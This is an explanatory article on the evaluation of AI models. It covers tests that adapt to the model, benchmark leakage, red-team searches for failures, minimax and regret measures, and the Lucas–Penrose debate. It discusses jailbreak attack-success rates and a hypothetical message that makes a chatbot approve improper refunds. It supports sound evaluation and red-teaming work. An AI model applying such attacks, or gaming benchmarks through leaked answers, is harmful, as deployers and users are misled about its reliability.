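# Does a test that adapts to the model being tested show a real weakness?

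## How a test can depend on the model it tests

An AI evaluation is a test of a *model*. A model is a program, such as the one behind a chatbot, whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A tester gives the model *questions*, marks the answers and combines the marks into a *score*. Questions include tasks such as naming the object in a photograph or repairing faulty software. A *benchmark* is a collection of questions, usually public, with an agreed way of marking, so that people in different places can compare models. Language models often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to testing from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends several attempts at each question.

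Most benchmarks use questions chosen without regard to the particular model being tested, but in other tests the questions depend on the model. For example, an attacker studies a system before deciding what to type, and a computerized exam picks a harder question after a right answer. Such tests can produce alarming or impressive results, but it isn't obvious what those results prove, because the tester went looking for them.

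Suppose a railway company wants a chatbot to answer passengers' questions about fares and refunds. In a *fixed test*, the tester chooses the questions before seeing the model. For example, the company writes 100 questions and asks every chatbot it considers the same 100. In an *adaptive test*, the questions depend on the model or on its answers. For example, the tester notices a wrong answer about a refund and asks five more questions about refunds. The *test class* is the set of all questions the tester may choose from, stated in advance. Here, it could be anything a passenger could ask in English about the company's own trains, which rules out airline fares and riddles.

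A *test procedure* is a rule that takes a model and returns a test for it. For example, the rule "ask the 100 questions, find the topic with the most errors, then ask 20 more on that topic" can give different chatbots different follow-up questions. In symbols, a procedure T assigns a test T(M) to each model M, and a fixed test is the special case in which T(M) is the same for every M. The *search budget* is the amount of queries, computing time or human hours the tester may use to look for a test, such as 500 messages and one afternoon. When the tester plays an attacker, a *threat model* describes what that attacker knows, may change and can use. For example, the attacker might be a passenger who can type anything into the chat window, cannot see the company's instructions to the chatbot, and gives up after an hour.

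### Why testers adapt at all

A fixed test is useful because every model takes the same one. But developers know the well-known benchmarks and build models with them in mind, so over time the models come to depend on the test, even though the test does not adapt to them.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) separates two ways this happens. A developer may optimize towards a benchmark without using its questions, for instance by training on similar ones or guessing what the marking rewards. Or the benchmark's own questions may enter the training data, so that the model can answer correctly from recall. To study the first, the researchers compared models' scores on 89 familiar programming tasks with their scores on slightly changed versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of that drop could come from the changed tasks being harder,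 so the evidence is only suggestive.

The evidence of leaked questions is much stronger. After answering one problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, with their reference solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. None of the four was in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval in this way. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among four models. This correction is harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of the leaked questions unaided, so its score without the leak would probably be between the two.

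A controlled experiment gives a cleaner idea of what leakage is worth. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained copies of one small model on different data. A copy that saw 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. A copy that saw slightly fewer examples, among them three repetitions of all six benchmarks, averaged 53.3%. (A copy with 1.2 million clean examples reached 61.2%, so leakage is a cheap substitute for better training and not the only route to a high score.)

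Fixed tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a leading benchmark of software repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is leakage, since every frontier model the company probed could reproduce the reference fix or the exact wording of some tasks. The other is faulty problems. Engineers audited 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, such as a marking script that required a function name not given in the task. A model that failed one of these flawed problems may still have repaired the software correctly.

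Benchmarks can also *saturate*, which means that the best models score so close together, near the highest level yet reached, that the differences between them can't be distinguished from noise. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the gap between the first and fifth models on each of 60 language benchmarks with the gap expected from measurement error, and found high or very high saturation in 29. Models may score alike because they have mastered the task, but a saturated benchmark can also hide large differences. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of two models that scored 91.3% and 90.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions but differed by more than 20 points on a harder set.

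One remedy is to keep the test fixed but secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes such a programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which scores models on unseen data. Secrecy should help prevent leaks, but it is less clear whether it keeps a benchmark useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though the comparison is weak because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. The alternative is to change the questions according to the model being tested.

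### Three purposes, one chatbot

Testers adapt a test for three very different purposes: to find a failure, to match the difficulty to the test-taker, or to find a success. In an invented example, a railway company's chatbot gets 70 of the company's 100 questions right.

The company now hires a red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf. The team reads the 30 wrong answers, notices that many concern journeys that run past midnight, and writes new questions about such journeys until it has ten that the chatbot gets wrong every time, for a score of zero. Security researchers do much the same when they attack a published defence.

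An examiner who wants to know how good the chatbot is would instead begin with a question of medium difficulty, go harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one, and settle where the chatbot gets about half the questions right. Wang and colleagues argue that questions at this level are the most informative, because those that a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails do little to locate its ability. Their search gives each candidate question a reward of 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the share of attempts the model passes. The reward is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero for questions that the model always passes or always fails. Because the test is designed to produce a score of about 50%, that score alone doesn't show how able the chatbot is. Testers instead report the difficulty level at which the chatbot scores 50%, which they calculate with a statistical model called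 item response theory.

A third tester wants to see the chatbot's best work, so they keep the 100 questions but change the text around them, attaching the timetable and telling the chatbot to work out the dates before answering. After a dozen versions, the score is 88. Evaluators call this elicitation. It can also overfit, because a prompt tuned on 100 questions may work only on those 100. NAAIMES therefore advises testers to tune on one part of the questions, typically 70–80%, and report the score on the rest, which they should not look at until they finish tuning.

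So one chatbot has scored 70%, 0%, 50% and 88% without anyone cheating. A manager would be wrong to take the 0% as the share of passengers who get a right answer, or to rely on the 88% when planning to run the chatbot without the timetable.

### The adversarial examiner

In *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, Shu, Liu and colleagues (2019) made an early and explicit proposal to choose each question based on the model's past answers. They compared a fixed test to a standardized exam and their own method to an interview, in which the examiner can start with general topics and then ask more about the ones the candidate handles badly. Their motive was safety. If a test for a self-driving car has a million pictures of a clear road and one of a baby in front of the car, a model that always drives on gets an almost perfect average.

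Their models named objects in computer-drawn pictures. Let z be a three-dimensional object, s the conditions under which a program draws it (camera angle, distance, lighting), g(z, s) the resulting picture, f the model, y(z) the object's true name, and L a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. An ordinary test draws the conditions at random and averages L. The adversarial examiner aims instead at

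(1/N) Σᵢ max over s in S of L( f(g(zᵢ, s)), y(zᵢ) )

which is the average, over N objects, of the model's error under the worst conditions in S. The set S is the test class, and it should contain only conditions under which a person would still give the object the same name. Nobody can try every s, so the examiner searches. It proposes conditions, sees how badly the model does, and uses the whole history to propose the next ones, for up to 500 steps.

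Shu and colleagues tried two search methods on two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet34. The figures are the average probability each network gave to the correct label.

| Network | Search method | Start | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Reinforcement learning | 64% | 66% | 19% | 2% |
| AlexNet | Bayesian optimization | 60% | 44% | 30% | 25% |
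| ResNet34 | Reinforcement learning | 69% | 69% | 39% | 13% |
| ResNet34 | Bayesian optimization | 64% | 55% | 48% | 46% |

A tester who used reinforcement learning and stopped after 100 steps would have reported no weakness. The result for the same network and test class ranges from 66% to 2% depending on the search budget, so a score from an adaptive test means little unless the tester also reports the search method and how long it ran.

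The best evidence that the examiner found a real weakness comes from one that the researchers planted. They trained a network only on pictures taken from within 30 degrees of the horizontal, then let the examiner search all angles. For cans, the only class they plotted, the failures included two large clusters: cans seen from above and cans seen from below. Other failures are harder to interpret. Barrels and bowls did badly partly because they look alike from underneath, and a person might confuse them too. The researchers also changed one sign in the search procedure to look for the conditions under which the network did best, and found a view of a piano that it recognized with full confidence.

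The idea behind the adversarial examiner is still used, now with language models as both examiner and subject. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, had one language model read another's right and wrong answers, form a hypothesis about its weaknesses and write new questions to probe them. They report that strong evaluators find failures easily. But an invented question, unlike a picture of a known object, can be faulty. Without a second model to judge the questions, many of the apparent failures would have been the evaluator's mistakes. The judge rejected between 40% and 70% of the proposed questions, depending on the subject.

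### The worry, and what "real weakness" could mean

If failures are this easy to find, perhaps a tester who can examine a model before choosing the test can make any model fail. A failure would then not be evidence of a weakness. A result is evidence of a weakness only if it is more likely when the weakness is present than when it is absent. If the search always finds a failure, the probability of failure is one for good and bad models alike, so the result can't distinguish them.

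That argument is sound when the only evidence is that a search found some failure, but it has less force against a comparison of models within one test class and one search budget. When Shu and colleagues gave the reinforcement-learning examiner 200 steps against versions of ResNet34, the version trained on ten pictures of each object still gave the right name a probability of 64%, and the version trained on one picture of each gave it 19%. Both versions did badly under the search, but the one trained on more pictures did less badly, as one would expect. This result covers only a handful of image networks, though, and it doesn't show how much of the difference would remain if the test class included everything a person can type.

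Whether a failure shows a "real weakness" also depends on what that term means. It has at least three meanings, and evidence for one can be useless for another.

A "real" weakness may mean one that an attacker can exploit. Suppose a bizarre message makes a railway's chatbot approve refunds it should refuse. No honest passenger would ever send it, but one dishonest passenger could find it and send it a thousand times. The weakness is real in this sense if someone with the knowledge and budget specified in the threat model could find the message.

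Calling a weakness real may mean that the failure will occur in ordinary use. In that sense, how rare the failure is matters, and an adaptive test is a poor guide to this, since the tester picked questions the model gets wrong. To learn how often passengers get wrong answers, the company needs a sample of what passengers ask. NAAIMES makes a related distinction between average accuracy, for typical performance, and worst-case statistics, for assessing risk. But the case that matters most can also be very rare, such as the one in a million in which a baby is in front of the car.

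A failure may also mean that the model lacks an ability. This is the hardest of the three to establish, since the fault may lie in the question's wording or in what the model was given. If the chatbot gets nine of the red team's ten questions about journeys past midnight right once it has the timetable and an instruction to work out the dates, then it can do the arithmetic, and the company would be wrong to conclude from the score of zero that it can't. Passengers will still get the wrong refund if they use the chatbot when it doesn't have the timetable.

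## What changes when the model or the test is chosen first

The worry that a tester can make any model fail has two readings. It could mean that each model has some test that it fails, perhaps a different one for each model, or that a single test exists that all models fail. The difference lies in the order of two phrases that logicians call *quantifiers*: "for every" and "there is". "For every passenger there is a train that stops near their home" is true of a good railway, but "there is a train that stops near every passenger's home" would need a very slow train. The two claims about models are:

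- For every model there is a test that it fails.
- There is a test that every model fails.

The second claim implies the first, because a test that every model fails is also a test that each one fails, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a railway company is considering three chatbots, each with a single fault. Model 1 gets journeys past midnight wrong, Model 2 gets child fares wrong, and Model 3 gets bicycle reservations wrong. The test class contains one test on each subject.

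| | Test 1 (midnight) | Test 2 (child fares) | Test 3 (bicycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | fail | pass | pass |
| Model 2 | pass | fail | pass |
| Model 3 | pass | pass | fail |

A tester who looks at each model before choosing its test can make all three models fail. If the tester must give every model the same test, exactly one model will fail, whichever test they pick. The models are the same in both cases, so the difference in results comes entirely from whether the model or the test is chosen first.

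The tester could avoid this by giving every model all three tests, and each model would then pass two of them, but this only works because the test class is tiny. In a realistic class, the tester can't ask everything a passenger might type and has to leave almost all of it out. Looking at the model first helps them decide what to keep.

### The minimax inequality

Let L(m, t) be 1 if model m fails test t and 0 if it passes. The *minimax inequality* compares the two orders of choice:

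sup over t of [ inf over m of L(m, t) ] ≤ inf over m of [ sup over t of L(m, t) ]

Here "sup" means the largest value and "inf" the smallest, or the tightest upper and lower bounds when no largest or smallest value exists. On the left, the tester chooses a test first, and a developer responds with the model that does best on it. On the right, the developer chooses a model first, and the tester responds with the test on which that model does worst.

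In the table, every test has a model that passes it, so the left side is 0. Every model has a test that it fails, so the right side is 1.

The inequality holds for any table of numbers. Take any test t₀ and any model m₀. The best model on t₀ does no worse on it than m₀ does, and m₀ does no worse on t₀ than on its own worst test. Therefore

inf over m of L(m, t₀) ≤ L(m₀, t₀) ≤ sup over t of L(m₀, t)

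Since this is true for every pair, it is true when t₀ is the test that makes the left end largest and m₀ is the model that makes the right end smallest. If the table is finite and every entry is 0 or 1, the inequality restates the implication between the two claims. The left side is 1 exactly when there is a test that every model fails, and the right side is 1 exactly when every model fails at least one test. The numerical version is more useful because it also covers partial failures, such as the share of questions a model gets wrong.

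Game theorists call the side that commits first the leader and the other the follower. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) applies this idea to attacks on image classifiers, with a separate solution for each order of play, and argues that it is a fallacy to evaluate a defence as a static problem. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) points out that following is never worse than leading in a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain. The two orders give the same result only if the game has a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), this means that the attack is the best one against the current classifier and the classifier is the best one against the current attack. The chatbot table has no such pair.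 If Model 1 faces Test 1, the developer would rather switch to Model 2, the tester would then switch to Test 2, and so on round the table.

Which side follows depends largely on who can change faster. Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers can write messages to get past it, so they follow. If the filter's owner retrains it every few hours and the spammers change their messages once a week, the owner follows. By the same reasoning, developers follow when a public benchmark stays the same for two years, which is one reason to expect good scores on it. A red team follows when it attacks a released model that won't change until the next version.

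Choosing second is a sure advantage only when the two sides' interests are directly opposed. Zrnic and colleagues work through a case where they aren't. An institution uses linear regression to predict an outcome for applicants, who can shift their recorded features by a limited amount to raise the prediction. With a limit of 2 and a true coefficient vector of length 1, the institution's loss beyond unavoidable noise is 0.40 if it commits first and 0.25 if the applicants do. Committing first also helps the applicants, raising their gain from 0.40 to 0.50. A tester can therefore use the minimax inequality to judge how much failure to expect from each order of choice, but not to decide which order is better for everyone involved.

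### A model drawn at random

Now suppose the company runs all three chatbots and picks one at random, with equal probability, each time a passenger writes. If the tester must choose a test before the draw, the selected model fails a third of the time, whichever test the tester chooses. If the tester sees the draw first, the model always fails. With the same table, the failure rate is therefore 0 when the developer sees the test first, 1/3 when neither side sees the other's choice, and 1 when the tester sees the model first.

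Randomness also closes the gap between the two sides of the inequality if both the tester and the developer may use it. A tester who picks one of the three tests at random gets a failure a third of the time against any model. This is both the highest failure rate the tester can guarantee and the lowest the developer can guarantee. Either of them can safely announce their probabilities in advance, as long as they keep the actual draw secret. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, proved that the gap also closes in the game between an image classifier and an attacker who alters its inputs, if both may randomize. They also gave the first algorithms for training a mixture of classifiers that comes close to the best achievable result.

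Random choice offers little protection against an attacker who can try again. If each attempt brings a fresh draw, someone who keeps sending Test 1 has a 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%, chance of seeing at least one failure in five attempts, and a 98% chance in ten. An attacker may also find an input that works under most draws, though the table contains none. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, warns that even an exponentially large number of possible draws may not make an attack much harder, because an input that works on a moderate number of them often works on new ones too. It suggests first running the attack with the randomness switched off. If the attack still fails, it is probably broken, and its failure isn't evidence about the defence.

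### Avoidable failure and regret

Models 1, 2 and 3 all fail when the tester sees the model before choosing the test. Two natural ways of comparing each model with its rivals can help decide whether failing makes it weak.

A model's *avoidable failure* is its worst-case failure on the test class, beyond what the best single rival would suffer on that class:

A(m) = sup over t of L(m, t) − inf over m′ of [ sup over t of L(m′, t) ]

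Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, introduced this quantity under the name "adversarial regret", for decisions that rest on uncertain predictions. Ordinary *regret*, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, instead compares the model with the best rival on each test separately, then takes the largest gap:

R(m) = sup over t of [ L(m, t) − inf over m′ of L(m′, t) ]

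Avoidable failure uses the same rival for every test in the class, while regret can use a different rival for each test. In both formulas, m′ ranges over all the models in the comparison, including m itself.

Every model in the table has a worst-case failure of 1, as does its best single rival, so each model's avoidable failure is 1 − 1 = 0. But two rivals pass the test that a model fails, so each model's regret is 1 − 0 = 1. If we add a Model 4 that passes every test, the best single rival's worst-case failure falls to 0. The avoidable failure of Models 1, 2 and 3 then rises to 1, although their answers haven't changed, and their regret stays at 1.

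Regret is never smaller than avoidable failure, as Kurtz and van Parys note. On the test where a model does worst, regret subtracts the failure of whichever rival does best on that test, while avoidable failure subtracts the lowest worst-case failure of any single rival. The first amount can't be larger than the second, because no rival's worst case can be better than the best result on that test.

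The two measures can favour different models, and *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in each direction. In the first, a model must guess the average of the numbers from a source without knowing which of two sources it will face. One source always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The error is the squared distance between the guess and the number. A guess of 0.3 has an average error of 0.04 on the steady source and 0.29 on the noisy one, while a guess of 0.6 has average errors of 0.25 and 0.26. The guess of 0.6 therefore has the smaller worst case and an avoidable failure of zero. But 0.25 of the error on the noisy source is noise that no guess can remove. Regret subtracts the error of the better guess on each source, and it favours 0.3, whose largest regret is 0.03,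 compared with 0.21 for 0.6.

Benchmarks with faulty questions have the same problem. If every model does badly on some questions because the marking is wrong, those questions can dominate the worst case and hide real differences on the others.

The second example goes the other way. The errors below follow Agarwal and Zhang, with their small unspecified quantity set to 0.01.

| | Error on Test 1 | Error on Test 2 | Worst case | Avoidable failure | Regret |
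|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Model C | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

Regret slightly favours Model B, although B does terribly on Test 2 and C is almost as good on Test 1. This happens because Model A, which is useless on Test 2, gets a perfect score on Test 1. Neither B nor C comes near that score, so their regret on Test 1 outweighs C's large advantage on Test 2. Agarwal and Zhang call C arguably the right choice.

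Kurtz and van Parys make a similar complaint that regret is too optimistic. In their example, a planner must place a hub near customers whose locations are uncertain. The location that minimized regret had a higher cost than the one chosen by trusting the prediction, both when the prediction was right and in the worst case at every level of prediction error they considered. Minimizing regret had moved the hub to capture savings available only in favourable cases.

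It isn't obvious how often the choice of measure matters in practice. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) studies this choice for linear regression when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. As the difference shrinks towards zero, minimizing the worst case also achieves the best possible rate for regret. For larger differences, it can fall short by a factor that grows with the number of dimensions, though not in every problem. This suggests that the choice matters most when the test class reaches far beyond the conditions a model was built for, as it often does in adaptive tests.

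The right measure of weakness depends on who is asking. For security, worst-case failure matters most, because a thief who wants an improper refund from one chatbot doesn't care whether its rivals would also have paid. A company choosing a single chatbot for all its passengers should care about avoidable failure. Where that is zero, as in the original three-model table, replacing Model 1 with Model 2 just swaps one fault for another. An engineer who wants to know whether the model lacks an ability will learn more from regret, because a rival that passes the test shows that a model can find the answer. Model 1 seems to have a real fault without being weak compared with the other two.

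Both measures also depend on which rivals are in the comparison. A chatbot that refuses every refund can never approve one it should have refused, so including it would make every other chatbot's failures on a test of refund fraud look avoidable, even though no railway could use it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* asks people who propose a defence to report its accuracy on ordinary inputs too. It makes sense to apply the same condition to rivals and count only those that can do the job.

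### One procedure for every model

"For every model there is a test that it fails" allows a different test for each model, so it may seem that the results can't be compared. But the claim has an equivalent form. If every model has a test that it fails, let T be a rule that returns one such test for each model. Then:

- There is a test procedure T such that every model m fails T(m).

"There is" now comes first, as in the stronger of the two original claims, but it refers to a procedure, not a single test.

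Researchers often define an attack as a procedure that is given the model. In the game that *Position* (2024) describes, the attacker chooses a procedure that takes an input, its correct label and the deployed model, and returns an altered input. A *jailbreak* is an attack that gets a chatbot to comply with requests it should refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreaking method as a process that takes a system, a set of harmful requests and a judge of success, and returns a set of ways to alter the requests.

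A procedure that defeats good and bad models alike can't distinguish between them. An example is a diagonal construction, which takes a model's own answer and requires the opposite. Comparison also requires the same search budget for each model, as the chatbot table shows. Suppose the procedure is to run Tests 1, 2 and 3 in order and stop at the first failure. It finds the fault in every model with a budget of three tests, but with a budget of two it misses only the fault in Model 3, which is no better than the others. Picking two of the three tests at random would be fairer, since it would find each model's fault with probability 2/3. Using one procedure and one budget makes results comparable, but they still describe how the models do against that particular search.

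Giving one attack more attempts than another can produce large differences in published results. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison of two jailbreaking methods on a version of Meta's Llama 2 chatbot. The newer method had an attack success rate of 89%, and the older one 31%. For the newer method, the testers generated 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings for how the chatbot picks its words, and scored the most promising one. For the older method, they generated only one response. If a request succeeds only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the newer method is better.

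To test the effect of repetition alone, researchers sent 160 unaltered requests to a smaller Llama 2 chatbot 50 times each, at a setting that makes its responses more varied. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model. The studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of that method's apparent effectiveness could come from the number of attempts.

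Even with the same procedure and budget, the scoring can favour one model. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each comply with half of the harmful requests, and an automatic judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge's errors are mostly false positives on one system and mostly false negatives on the other, the average reported compliance rates can be 60% and 46%. They recommend checking the judge's error rates separately for each system.

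A raw attack success rate can also include mistakes that the model would have made anyway. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, point out that this rewards attacks on models that were already poor. In one study they survey, the image classifier Inception-v3 mislabeled 45.4% of pictures on average under attack. In another study, the same type of network mislabeled 23.8% of unaltered pictures. Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose subtracting the square of the ordinary error rate from the square of the error rate under attack, which gives this attack a score of only 0.149 out of a possible 1. The score separates the harm done by the attack from the errors that were there before, but it doesn't measure regret or avoidable failure because it doesn't compare the classifier with a rival.

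### One attack for all inputs, or one for each

The order of choice also matters when testing a single model with several inputs and several attacks. An attack here is a recipe for altering any input. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an example with two inputs and two attacks that each work on one of the inputs.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Better attack for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
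| Input 1 | error | correct | error |
| Input 2 | correct | error | error |
| Error rate | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The model errs half the time if the attacker must use the same attack on both inputs, and every time if the attacker can choose a separate attack for each. The gap can be much larger. With 100 inputs and 100 attacks that each work on a different input, the best single attack succeeds on 1% of the inputs, while choosing the best attack for each input succeeds on all of them.

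Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, gives a formal definition of each quantity. Let I(a, x) be 1 if attack a on input x leads the model to an output it should not give, and 0 otherwise. Then:

- Vulnerability to the worst fixed attack = sup over a of [ mean over x of I(a, x) ]
- Vulnerability to a pointwise-optimal adaptive attack = mean over x of [ max over a of I(a, x) ]

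The second quantity is at least as large as the first if the adaptive attacker has every attack that the fixed attacker has, because the best available attack on each input does at least as well as any particular one. Maloyan suggests using the difference to measure how much an attacker gains by adapting to each input. In the two-input example, the difference is 50 percentage points.

"Fixed" in these definitions means only that the attacker uses the same attack on every input. The attacker may still have chosen that attack after studying the model closely, so a low vulnerability to the worst fixed attack doesn't mean the model is safe from attackers who know how it works.

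Goodfellow and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* both recommend comparing defences by the share of inputs on which at least one attack succeeds. A defence that stops each attack on most inputs may look strong in a table with one error rate per attack, even if every input is vulnerable to at least one attack. This share is still only a lower bound on the true worst case, because an untried attack might work on the remaining inputs.

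But not every attacker can choose an attack for each input. Goodfellow mentions services that ban accounts for trying several attacks, and attackers who see the input only shortly before they must act. Suppose a railway closes a passenger's account after one suspicious message. A thief who can reach the chatbot only through that account gets one attempt and can't find out beforehand which attack will work, so the 50% figure applies in the two-input example. But a thief with a copy of the model can try both attacks on it first and send only the one that works, which brings the figure back to 100%.

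## Questions built to contradict a model's own answer

A tester can sometimes make a model fail without searching for a weakness. Suppose a tester asks Chatbot A, "Will Chatbot A answer 'no' to this question?", and accepts only "yes" or "no". "Yes" is wrong because A didn't answer "no", and "no" is wrong because A did. Chatbot B can answer the same question correctly, for example by saying "no" if A answered "yes".

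This is a diagonal construction, because the correct answer is always the opposite of A's own. The name comes from Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence of two symbols. Cantor took the first symbol of the first sequence, the second symbol of the second, and so on down the diagonal of the list, and swapped each one for the other symbol. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list in at least one place.

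Diagonal constructions are the extreme case of a test chosen after the model. They are simple enough for mathematicians to prove whether a single test defeats every model or each model needs a different one.

### Turing's reply to the mathematical objection

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing asked whether machines could think and addressed an argument of this type, which he called the "mathematical objection". Logicians had proved that any given computer, even one with unlimited memory, must fail on some questions. The objector concludes that machines have a disability that the human mind doesn't share.

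Turing's example of such a question is whether a machine with a certain description will ever answer "yes" to anything. For any machine M, we can design a second machine D that M will fail to answer correctly about. D contains a copy of M and, whatever it is asked, first uses the copy to work out how M would reply to "Will D ever answer 'yes' to any question?" If M would reply "yes", D answers "no" to everything. If M would reply "no", D answers "yes". Either way, M is wrong about D. If M never replies, D waits forever and never answers "yes", so the correct answer is "no", which M fails to give.

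Turing accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion, because nobody had proved that human minds are free of such limits. He added that people give too many wrong answers themselves to feel very superior. He also pointed out that there is "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines", since another machine may answer the same question correctly.

Every machine fails some question, but no single yes-or-no question makes every machine fail. One very simple machine answers "yes" to everything and another answers "no" to everything, so one of the two gets any such question right. These two machines also show that passing or failing such a question reveals little about intelligence.

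### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that Turing had given up too easily. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that no machine can be a complete model of a human mind. He relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about *formal systems*, which consist of starting assumptions and fixed rules for deriving further statements. A system is *consistent* if its rules never lead to both a statement and its denial. The argument has five steps:

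1. A machine has a definite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation, so we can write it down as a formal system. The statements it can produce as true are those that the system can prove.
2. Every consistent formal system that includes simple arithmetic has a *Gödel sentence*, which amounts to "this sentence is not provable in this system". A proof of it would lead to a contradiction, so it has no proof, and it is therefore true.
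3. A consistent machine that can do arithmetic therefore can't produce its own Gödel sentence as true.
4. A human mind can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
5. The mind can therefore do something that the machine can't. Since this holds for any machine, no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine makes a new machine, with a new Gödel sentence. Lucas also considered a machine with a built-in operation that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever. This machine too follows a finite rule, so it has a Gödel sentence that the operation never adds.

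Lucas answered Turing by describing the dispute as a game. The mechanist, who believes that the mind is a machine, first names a particular machine. Lucas then looks for something that the mind can do and this machine can't. The mechanist claims that a *single* machine can do everything the mind can, so Lucas can refute the claim by showing that every machine fails at something the mind can do. He was right that he doesn't need to defeat all machines at once, so choosing second doesn't invalidate his argument. But he needs the mind to win every round, so the argument depends heavily on step 4.

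Most of the objections are to that step. Gödel's proof shows only that if a system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and a machine can prove this about itself too. But by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent machine can't prove that it is consistent. To do better than the machine, a person must therefore know that the machine is consistent, and if the person is that machine, they must know this about themselves. Lucas replied that people must assume their own consistency in order to think at all. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that people could be inconsistent even if they have to assume that they aren't.

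Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its Gödel sentence, so Lucas's argument wouldn't apply to it. Lucas answered that human contradictions are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them, while an inconsistent machine would assert anything. This reply isn't decisive, because a contradiction could be so well hidden that nobody ever reasons from it.

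Krajewski (1988), in *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines*, objected that Lucas's argument begs the question. One way to see why is that Lucas can win every round only if he can always tell whether a formal system is consistent, which no program can do. Anyone who assumes that he can win every round has therefore already assumed that he is more than a machine.

Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a machine might be too complicated for anyone to work out its Gödel sentence. Lucas's argument then shows at most that either no machine has all of our arithmetical ability, or one does and we can't understand its description. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. David Lewis objected in 1969 that Lucas hadn't shown he could recognize all the arithmetical truths that his method is supposed to yield. Lucas answered that he needed only one truth that a machine couldn't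 produce. That is enough against one machine, but his conclusion covers all machines, so Lewis's objection seems to need a fuller answer.

In 1962 C. H. Whiteley replied with a sentence about Lucas himself: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas is consistent, he can't assert it, which makes it true, and everyone else can say so. Yet nobody would conclude that everyone else has a different kind of mind from his. Defenders of Lucas answer that he can understand why he can't consistently assert the sentence, and so recognize that it is true without asserting it. But a defender of machines could draw the same distinction. A better defence may be that "consistently assert" is vague, while a Gödel sentence is a precise statement about whole numbers.

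The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found two arguments in the second book, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and considered the less discussed one much more interesting. In this version, a mathematician supposes that a formal system F captures all her reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is *sound*, meaning that it proves only truths, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the supposition that she is F. She can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that sentence, although on her supposition she and F′ reason in exactly the same way. From this contradiction, she concludes that F doesn't capture her reasoning.

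Chalmers thought the weakest step was the claim that a mathematician knows her own reasoning is sound. Drew McDermott cast doubt on it with the example of Alfred Kempe, who published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879 containing an error that nobody found until 1890. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that his argument needs only the truths they regard as "unassailable". McDermott found this term too vague, and Kempe's readers may well have thought his proof unassailable until the error was found.

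Most logicians and philosophers who have studied these arguments think the arguments fail, though they disagree about where. The dispute is about what human minds can do, and it does not affect step 3.

### A sequence that a predictor always gets wrong

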